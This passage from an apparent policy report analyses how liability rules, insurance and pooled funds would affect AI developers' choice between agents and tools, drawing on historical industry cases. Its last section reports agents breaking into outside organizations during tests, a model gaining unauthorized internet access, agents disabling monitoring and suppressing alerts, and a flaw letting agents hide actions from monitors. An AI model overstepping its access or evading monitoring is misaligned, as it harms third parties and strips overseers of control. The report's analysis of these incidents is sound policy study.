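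Haykel's other alternative, a no-fault fund, would pay victims regardless of who was careless. Its effect on developers depends on who finances it. If a levy on agent revenue replaced liability altogether, the levy would have to reach 20 percent before this developer did better with tools than with agents.

Compulsory insurance could nearly make agents less profitable than tools, because keeping so much money available is expensive. If a law required $100 billion of cover on top of the developer's own $250 billion, the insurer would expect to pay out $1 billion a year, and keeping the money available would cost another $5 billion at the 5 percent used earlier. A requirement of about $105 billion would make tools more profitable if sellers of tools were exempt. If the government provided the cover and charged only the expected loss, the developer's total cost would fall to $4.4 billion. Some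 industry officials have asked for a government backstop of this general kind. No insurer currently sells cover on this scale, so a strict requirement would effectively ban agents.

An insurance mandate also requires liability, because a developer that owes nothing after an accident has no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that without liability, insurance probably won't make companies bear their costs.

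### Shared residual liability

Friedman proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it in full, the other frontier developers would have to cover the remainder. The proposal is based on the guaranty associations through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI products.

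Suppose there are five equal developers, each with $250 billion and a 1 percent yearly chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe. The one at fault pays $250 billion, and the other four owe $187.5 billion each. Every developer then expects to pay $2.5 billion a year for its own catastrophes and $7.5 billion for the others' catastrophes. Adding the $0.9 billion for smaller harms brings the total to $10.9 billion, the same as if each developer could pay for its own catastrophe in full.

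The formula for the shares determines whether this changes the product. If a developer that switched from agents to tools still owed an equal share, it would save only the $3.4 billion connected with its own agents, so it would keep them. If it owed nothing after switching, it would save the whole $10.9 billion and be better off by $1.2 billion a year. The formula would therefore have to measure autonomy, which computing power and model size don't measure directly. The effect would also weaken as developers switched. Once two of the five had done so, the other three could no longer raise $1 trillion, and each would expect to pay only $8.4 billion, less than its agents earned.

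Friedman puts more weight on another effect, that developers would have a reason to watch each other. In the example, safeguards that halved one developer's risk would save it $1.7 billion a year and save the other four a total of $3.75 billion. The developer would not spend $1.9 billion on the safeguards alone, but all five would gain by agreeing that each would do so. Such an agreement might include audits or shared safety tools, and Friedman suggests protecting it with an explicit exemption from antitrust law. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who supports holding developers liable, firmly opposes an antitrust exemption for them.

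A developer might take less care if its rivals paid for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make them pay only after the developer has exhausted its own funds. Victims already bear any loss the developer can't pay for, so its incentives would be no worse than they are now. He would allow exceptions if a bankruptcy might itself be dangerous, for example because a less careful company could buy the failed developer's technology. Making rivals pay sooner would weaken the developer's incentive to take care, though requiring it to repay them could restore some of that incentive. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would also do little if courts rarely found the developer at fault liable.

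### Bills in Congress and the states

Congress has several liability bills before it, but none is close to becoming law. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would change these estimates most broadly. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would make developers strictly liable for defective or unreasonably dangerous AI products. The text published by the U.S. Congress also addresses "unconscionable" limits on liability, which might weaken the contract terms that keep ordinary claims low. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that the bill covers both systems that make decisions and those that assist with them. Deployers could ask a court to dismiss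 them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. They could lose that protection if a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, so they have a reason to care how much the developer can pay.

Hawley's AI Agent Accountability Act, announced with Senator Chris Murphy, covers only hacking. According to MeriTalk, a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards, a standard close to negligence. Those who run agents would be liable for recklessness. The bill would make claims such as Hugging Face's easier to win, but a developer with reasonable safeguards could keep selling agents and owe nothing under it.

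Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups it with the Hawley and Murphy bill as a response to hacking. Both bills would mainly raise the share of losses that third parties recover. Even if that doubled payments for ordinary and severe harm, liability would rise only from $3.4 billion to $4.3 billion.

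Other proposals combine liability with limits on state law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers but let states give more protection. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a draft by Senate negotiators also contains a duty of care and would override state AI laws. If such a bill removed a stricter state rule, a developer's expected liability could fall despite the new duty.

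The FRONTIER Act is mainly about safety, but its requirements for audits and incident reports could also affect liability. Victims who learn from a report that an agent caused their loss can sue, which raises the recovery share. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A year's suspension of its agents would cost this developer more than all the liability in the base case.

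The November elections improved these bills' chances, but they are still not likely to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, so a bill would need his signature or the votes of at least 11 Republican senators.

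States may act sooner than Congress, and could adopt strict liability on their own. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would apply even if a model's only link to the state was that people there could use it. A developer selling a product nationwide would then have to consider the strictest state's rule, unless Congress overrode it. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, while Anthropic's draft bill would displace some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

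## Industries in which liability did or did not change the product

Several industries have faced much higher liability costs, relative to their sales, than any AI developer has faced over agents. Their history is a useful check on the earlier calculations, which depend on assumed figures. Some companies withdrew a product, others raised its price, and a few industries persuaded Congress to limit their liability.

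### Liability costs and product research

The broadest statistical evidence is in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore. They examined whether large American manufacturers with higher liability costs relative to sales also spent a larger share of sales on research in the 1980s. At the sample's average level of liability, liability raised research spending by 15 percent. The effect turned negative only at very high levels of liability. It was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid claims about defective designs.

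These results compare different companies at about the same time, so they can't fully separate cause from effect. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi notes that industries with many patents also tend to have high liability costs. Inventive companies may simply attract more lawsuits. If the effect is real, though, moderate liability would lead AI developers to spend more on safeguards and testing before it led them to give up agents.

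Viscusi also gives an example of liability costs that were high relative to sales. The drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over Copper-7, a contraceptive device with annual sales of $11 million. Legal defence alone cost almost 14 percent of sales, and Searle stopped selling the device.

### Suppliers of medical implants

A company may also stop selling its product for one use and keep selling it for others. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies such a withdrawal by the companies that supplied plastics and silicone to makers of medical implants.

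In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, each of which contained about five cents' worth of a DuPont polymer. The implants began to break apart, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had the money to pay. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material. It won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost over $40 million.

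DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, restricted sales for temporary ones and left its policy on other medical devices unchanged. Other suppliers also withdrew. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded that the implant maker cover any claims against them and prove it had the insurance to do so.

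Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American implant makers, who had less access to foreign materials, did worse than their foreign rivals. Patients might also have become wary of implants in general, but that would have hurt foreign makers too.

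In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from most liability for implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without counting any benefit from fewer failed implants.

Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI and robotics, where small companies build on inputs from large ones. A model developer could find itself in DuPont's position if a start-up's agent injured patients and the start-up went bankrupt. But implants brought material suppliers a tiny fraction of their revenue, while agents bring Anthropic about two thirds of its own in the middle case. A developer might therefore refuse to let its models control medical devices, but it would have much more to lose by withdrawing from agents altogether. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study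 by Galasso and Luo, also found a narrow effect, with lawsuits reducing new product launches only in the device category concerned.

### Childhood vaccines

Vaccine makers faced a similar surge in lawsuits over a product that governments wanted them to keep selling. Families claimed that the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine (DTP) had injured their children. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reports that suits rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. According to Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019), plaintiffs in 1984 demanded $1.3 billion, over 20 times that year's sales of the vaccine. The makers paid much less, but several companies stopped making vaccine.

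Lederle, one of the companies that stayed in the market, passed its liability costs on to buyers, who paid because they had no good substitute. The market price was $2.80 a dose in 1984, and the trade publication Pink Sheet reports that Lederle's price peaked at $11.40 in 1986. Lederle added a liability surcharge of $5.24 to each dose until January 1988, according to Pink Sheet.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most of these claims out of the ordinary courts. A tax on each dose funds compensation for injuries without proof of fault, and the makers are largely shielded from lawsuits, according to *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research*. Lederle later cut its price to $5.41, and buyers paid a tax of $4.56 on top. Almost half of the total still went to compensation, but the makers could now predict what they would owe. *Dispelling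 Vaccine Legal Myths* reports that the programme compensated just over 10,000 people for more than 5 billion doses between 2006 and 2023.

The vaccine did not become safer at the time. Polinsky and Shavell note that it stayed essentially the same while the lawsuits multiplied. Liability may not have been the main reason for the lack of innovation, since National Academies figures show that drug companies were already devoting a shrinking share of their research to vaccines and related products in the 1970s.

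AI developers could hope for liability protection similar to that of vaccine makers if governments came to regard agents as essential. Their case would be weaker, because many customers could use a tool-like system instead, and because vaccines protect people who never buy them. Agents also earn their developers far more than a cheap childhood vaccine earned its maker.

### Small aircraft and cars

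The cost of claims and legal defence for makers of small aircraft rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, according to Polinsky and Shavell. American companies delivered about 1,500 small aircraft in 1986, so the cost was roughly $140,000 per new aircraft. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes that year. Industry deliveries fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994.

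Much of the liability came from planes that manufacturers had sold decades earlier. A company that stopped production would still face those claims, with fewer new buyers to share the cost. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 therefore barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over planes and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and industry deliveries recovered to about 2,800 in 2000. That was only a sixth of the 1978 level, so liability was probably not the only cause of the decline. Fuel prices, recessions and a large supply of used planes had also hurt sales.

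AI developers that run their models on their own servers are less exposed to claims over old models, because they can switch off one that proves dangerous. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't switch off the copies, and could face claims over them for years.

The higher liability costs didn't make flying measurably safer. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for decades, and it fell more slowly after the costs rose. Polinsky and Shavell cite one study in which strict liability increased accidents, because it made new planes too expensive and pilots kept flying old ones. Liability could have a similar effect on AI if it raised the price of agents with strong safeguards and customers switched to cheaper ones with weaker safeguards.

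Car makers redesigned unsafe products mostly for reasons other than liability. The researcher John Graham examined five motor vehicle safety problems, including fuel tank fires in the Ford Pinto. He found that bad publicity and pressure from regulators would eventually have produced every improvement without liability, although lawsuits sometimes sped up the changes or added to the publicity.

These findings may understate how much liability could change agents. People who buy planes and cars care about their own safety, so a dangerous model loses sales. Agents can also harm third parties, whose losses may not affect sales. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger for such victims.

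### Cigarettes

The cigarette industry has survived the largest liability payments of any industry discussed here. According to Viscusi, it had not paid damages in any smoking case before 1998. In November of that year, the leading makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Earlier settlements with the other four states brought the total to about $246 billion, or nearly $10 billion a year.

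Americans were buying roughly 23 billion packs of cigarettes a year, so the tobacco settlement payments came to about 43 cents a pack, a fifth of the retail price before the settlement. The largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately. Many smokers were addicted and kept buying. The leading brands all faced similar costs, and the states passed laws to stop smaller makers from undercutting them. The settlement restricted advertising but left cigarettes on sale, much as Meta's later settlement with the states left social media available.

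The annual payments also rise and fall with cigarette sales, which gave the states a financial interest in the industry's survival. A single very large judgment would have been more dangerous to the companies. In 2000 a Florida jury awarded smokers $145 billion in punitive damages in a class action, but higher courts threw out the award.

AI developers could probably pass on part of a cost they all had to bear, but their business customers can cut back more easily than smokers can.

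### The cap on nuclear liability

Nuclear power differs from the other cases because the companies asked for protection from liability before they would build the product. In the 1950s, reactor makers and utilities told Congress they would not risk unlimited liability for a major accident. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could do up to $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers were willing to cover $60 million.

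The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's total liability for an accident at the resulting $560 million, 8 percent of the worst estimate. Congress later replaced most of the government cover with a pool funded by reactor operators. Today each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $160 million for each large reactor it owns, in yearly instalments. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for anything above that.

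The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost insurers about $71 million, too little to draw on the upper layer of coverage, which has never been used. Afterward, the operators founded an institute that inspects their plants and compares their safety. Pooled liability gave them a reason to watch each other, as Friedman expects it would among AI developers. They also feared that another accident would turn the public and regulators against the whole industry.

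The nuclear system relies on licensing and inspection to prevent disasters whose damages would exceed the liability cap, and nothing comparable applies to AI agents. Hyperdimensional suggests that pooled insurance might suit catastrophic AI risks once people understand them better.

The main argument for the 1957 cap was that companies would not build reactors without it. AI developers already sell agents with no such cap and very little insurance, so they evidently do not need a cap to build the product. That could change after a very large judgment, or if a law required more insurance than insurers would sell.

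### Tesla and driver assistance

Driving automation is the closest comparison to AI agents because companies have sold it in two forms. With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes while a person watches and takes over if necessary, whereas a driverless car has nobody at the wheel. The software acts on its own in both forms, so a car with driver assistance is closer to a guarded agent than to a tool-like system.

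The leading case on driver assistance arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through an intersection at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle, and the crash killed her and severely injured him.

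Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. The jury put the total loss at about $129 million, so Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million, which is less than its average daily revenue. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

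In November 2026 Tesla asked a federal appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side answers that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say in a brief that the verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*).

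The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, they want the court at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say is the limit in Florida law. The $200 million in punitive damages is 4.7 times the compensation Tesla owed but 1.6 times the victims' whole loss, so the result may depend on which figure the court counts as compensation.

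Since the verdict, Tesla has settled several other cases before trial. One, settled in September 2026, concerned a Tesla that hit a parked fire engine in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver. A judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead, as 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports. According to the same article, plaintiffs are demanding a total of up to $14.5 billion from Tesla over its driving systems. That is about 15 percent of its yearly revenue, but plaintiffs usually receive much less than they demand. Tesla has also had successes in court. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that another federal appeals court undid a class action over its claims about self-driving, so those customers may have to sue separately.

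Tesla has added safeguards, at least partly because of regulators. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, it recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. In 2024 it added the word "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. It still sells driver assistance. If a court mainly faults a company for exaggerating what its system could do, the company can reduce its liability by advertising more modestly, without changing the system. AI developers could do the same by describing their agents as needing supervision.

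### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless services have no driver to share the blame, so liability should affect them more. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise then stopped its service nationwide. It reportedly paid the victim between $8 million and $12 million, and it paid about $2 million in fines. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the technology into driver assistance for its own cars.

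General Motors replaced an autonomous product with a supervised one, but the payments were far too small to explain the decision. The company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The suspension had also cost Cruise much more than the victim's compensation by stopping its revenue and damaging its reputation.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was operating in the same city under the same liability law. It grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025. Its low rate of insurance claims helps explain why liability did not stop it. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. If each injury claim had cost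 $1 million, the two would have come to about 8 cents a mile, while passengers pay several dollars a mile.

Waymo employees helped write the comparison, and the distance is too short to draw much of a conclusion about deaths. Viscusi cites an American rate of 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles in 2008. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 0.3 deaths over the same distance. Still, a company that owns its cars and is liable for all their mistakes has a strong reason to prevent crashes, and Waymo appears to have prevented most of them.

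An AI developer usually has less control over its agents than Waymo has over its vehicles. Waymo chooses the streets, maintains the vehicles and can stop them all at once, while a developer's customers decide what an agent can access and what it should do. The comparison fits best when a developer runs agents itself, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### A person to take the blame

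Shared fault can give a company a reason to keep a person nominally in charge. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Its software had detected her but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

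This can favour the more dangerous product. Suppose supervised cars cause $120 million of harm a year and courts assign two thirds of the fault to their drivers, so the company pays $40 million. Driverless cars would cause only $60 million of harm, but the company would pay for all of it. Liability then gives the company a reason to keep selling the supervised cars, even though they do twice the harm. Punitive damages can remove this advantage, as they did in the Key Largo case, where Tesla was one-third responsible but owed almost twice the victims' whole loss.

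Courts may also be harder on unfamiliar risks. Viscusi asked a group of state judges to advise a drug company on which of two drugs to sell. The old drug had a known 1 in 100,000 risk of a fatal reaction. The new drug's risk was uncertain, with a best estimate of 1 in 150,000. Although the new drug was probably safer, 57 percent of the judges chose the old one, explaining that companies get less blame for well-known hazards. A company might likewise expect less blame for a familiar human error than for a rarer error by a machine.

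According to Hyperdimensional, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that nobody can deploy powerful AI today unless a human takes legal responsibility for it. A developer could meet that requirement without making its agent any safer. If one employee has to approve 2,000 of an agent's commands in an eight-hour day, the employee has about 14 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. If a command then erases a database, the developer can point to the approval, even though the agent was still acting autonomously in practice.

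In a system that really works as a tool, the person has the time, information and skill to reject a bad proposal. Courts could distinguish it from a system where human approval is a formality by looking at how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they refuse. Developers will have a reason to make review effective if courts ask whether it could have prevented the harm, but if courts accept any click as human control, liability will encourage developers to add more clicks.

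### What separated the cases

The figures below measure slightly different things, but they give a rough idea of how large liability was when companies made their decisions.

| Product | Liability relative to sales | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont's polymer for jaw implants | Thousands of times sales | Stopped supplying permanent implants |
| DTP vaccine | Surcharge equal to nearly half the 1986 peak price | Some makers left; Lederle raised prices |
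| Cigarettes | About a fifth of the retail price | Raised prices and kept selling |
| Small aircraft | About a sixth of industry sales in 1986 | Cessna stopped making piston planes; others cut production |
| Copper-7 | 14 percent, for legal defence alone | Withdrew the device |
| Tesla's driving systems | 0.3 percent of yearly revenue, for the Miami verdict | Settled other cases and kept selling |

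Profit margins explain part of the difference. Searle withdrew Copper-7 when liability cost 14 percent of sales, while cigarette makers survived a higher percentage. For Anthropic, tools would become more profitable than agents only if liability exceeded 33 percent of agent revenue in the middle case. In the low case the threshold is 16 percent, close to Searle's 14 percent. In the earlier calculation, a developer with limited funds faced liability of about 7 percent of agent revenue.

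A seller facing liability can raise its price if customers have no alternative, as with vaccines, and can withdraw the product more easily if it has another profitable one, as DuPont did. AI developers have another product to sell, but it would bring in much less than agents do.

Sellers passed on liability costs most easily when all their competitors faced them too. A uniform liability rule would therefore probably raise the price of agents and reduce their use at the margin, as the theory of activity levels predicts.

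The last difference is how concentrated the harm was. A crash or a failed implant causes one person a large loss. Smoking causes far more harm in total, but it is spread over millions of people and many years, and companies long argued that smokers had accepted the risk. Software agents have so far caused mostly financial losses, which are harder to recover than losses from physical injury. Agents that control vehicles, medical equipment or industrial machinery are the most likely to follow the pattern of cars and implants. Developers may keep humans in control of those uses while selling autonomous agents for office work and coding.

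## What developers and investors have done since agents began causing harm

In 2026, after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, AI developers faced a choice similar to General Motors'. They could stop selling agents, add safeguards or carry on. Their response is useful evidence because, unlike the earlier calculations, it doesn't depend on an assumed recovery share. Their motives are harder to establish. A company might isolate its tests because it expects lawsuits, or because it wants to satisfy regulators, reassure customers or protect its own computers.

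### The pauses and withheld releases

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work job by job. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

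On 18 August, OpenAI attributed the training pause to the break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety policy. It mentioned no legal claim. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest training run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments in early September.

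Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A month before publishing it, Anthropic had admitted that its models had entered three outside organizations during tests. It isn't clear whether all of the paused training environments are back in use, but Anthropic kept releasing models, including Opus 5.5 in September.

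The restrictions on Astra changed the product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the model's "Critical" rating on 1 September. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. For other customers, OpenAI's monitoring software can interrupt the agent. If the software flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review it before the agent continues. If the customer has connected their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks.

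In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, now without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that the models practise on. OpenAI needs it to keep building the agents it sells, such as Dots, which browse the live internet and use apps for customers.

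By 28 September OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Seven weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters because the new model is also rated "Critical" for cyber risk and "High" for its ability to speed up AI development.

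| Decision | Known suit against the company over its agents | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause, July–August | None | The break-in and Astra's cyber capability | Delay; largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic's paused environments, by 31 August | None | Alignment and security | Delay of several weeks |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra, 1 September | None | Misuse and unauthorized actions | Guarded agent |
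| OpenAI's second training pause, September | None | A model's unauthorized internet access | Delay; training restarted offline on 1 October |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, by 28 September | Florida's motion, the day the news broke | Results of internal safety tests | Delay; guarded successor on 17 November |

None of these decisions replaced an agent with a tool-like system.

### Why the companies held back

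OpenAI and Anthropic made most of these decisions before anyone had sued them over an agent's actions. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported that LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September. California followed in November. Florida had sued in June, but its suit at first concerned what ChatGPT said to its users. Hugging Face, which had the best claim, never sued. Its chief executive said the company had neither the time nor the resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*.

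Liability could still have been a motive despite the order of events. A company's lawyers can anticipate a claim months before anyone files it, and a second break-in after a publicized first one would be much harder to defend.

OpenAI's disclosures are better evidence about its motives. Since July it has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Some of them presumably didn't know, so telling them created potential claimants. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to pay as little as possible, it would have had reason to stay quiet, by the same logic as Ramakrishnan's argument about test records. But privacy and security laws may have required some of the notices, and California alleges that OpenAI still hasn't disclosed most of the cases in which it lost control of agents.

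Regulation probably had some influence. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow their own published safety policies and to report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical", so it could not ignore the safeguards its policy requires at that level. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a two-week pause in training, so the company would not have stopped just to avoid the fine.

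Some of the changes protect OpenAI more than outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions encrypting checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, which makes a valuable asset harder to steal. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. That gives OpenAI good reason to isolate its agents even if no outsider could sue.

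Staff and public opinion may also have influenced developers. In July, senior employees at several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support for a global effort. These employees would be hard to replace, but there is no direct evidence that their statement led to the August pauses. In September, Altman wrote that the world "deserves confidence" in how American companies develop AI, which suggests concern about reputation.

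OpenAI has spent substantially on these safeguards. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company moved 25 percent of its production engineers to security work around August. OpenAI's software now checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers.

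The developer with limited funds in the earlier calculation expected to pay $3.4 billion a year in liability. If it spent, hypothetically, $5 billion a year on the computing it monitored, the monitoring would cost $1 billion and would have to prevent almost 30 percent of that liability to pay for itself. This is possible if the monitoring works well. Monitoring could prevent less and still be worth its cost if it also kept customers and protected the company's own systems.

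METR and Redwood Research, two safety organizations that reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

Lawsuits may have more influence on the next decisions. On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research and others would evaluate its models independently. OpenAI had presumably been arranging this for some time, so the suit probably didn't prompt the evaluations. According to the Associated Press, California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices.

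An order to surrender profits is based on what the company gained, whereas damages are based on the harm it caused. If a court took all of OpenAI's profit from agents, agents would be worth nothing to the company even if they had done little harm. A narrower order seems more likely, because the complaint is about inadequate safeguards. Suppose OpenAI had saved $300 million by not monitoring its tests properly. An order to give up that sum would remove the reward for carelessness and leave agents with proper safeguards as profitable as before.

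### Two decisions about selling shares

OpenAI has also postponed going public. On 12 September, amid growing public fear of AI catastrophes, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He said the company had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He later added that shareholders' short-term expectations could clash with slowing down for safety (Yeniçağ, *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*). He also said that OpenAI would not stop developing frontier models.

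In *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*, Taube cites volatile markets and high interest rates as reasons for the postponement. Oura, which makes smart rings, also postponed its listing, so a company could have reason to delay without having a problem with agents. Liability could also have contributed, since a company that sells shares must disclose its legal risks and can face shareholder suits if the disclosure is misleading. But nobody at OpenAI has given this as a reason. Altman said on 18 November that the company still plans to list eventually.

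In the prospectus it made public on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that claims over its agents could be "significant and unpredictable" and that the limits on liability in its contracts might not hold. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another passage about systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." Anthropic went ahead with the share sale about three weeks later, pricing its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range that Business Today reports it had set the week before.

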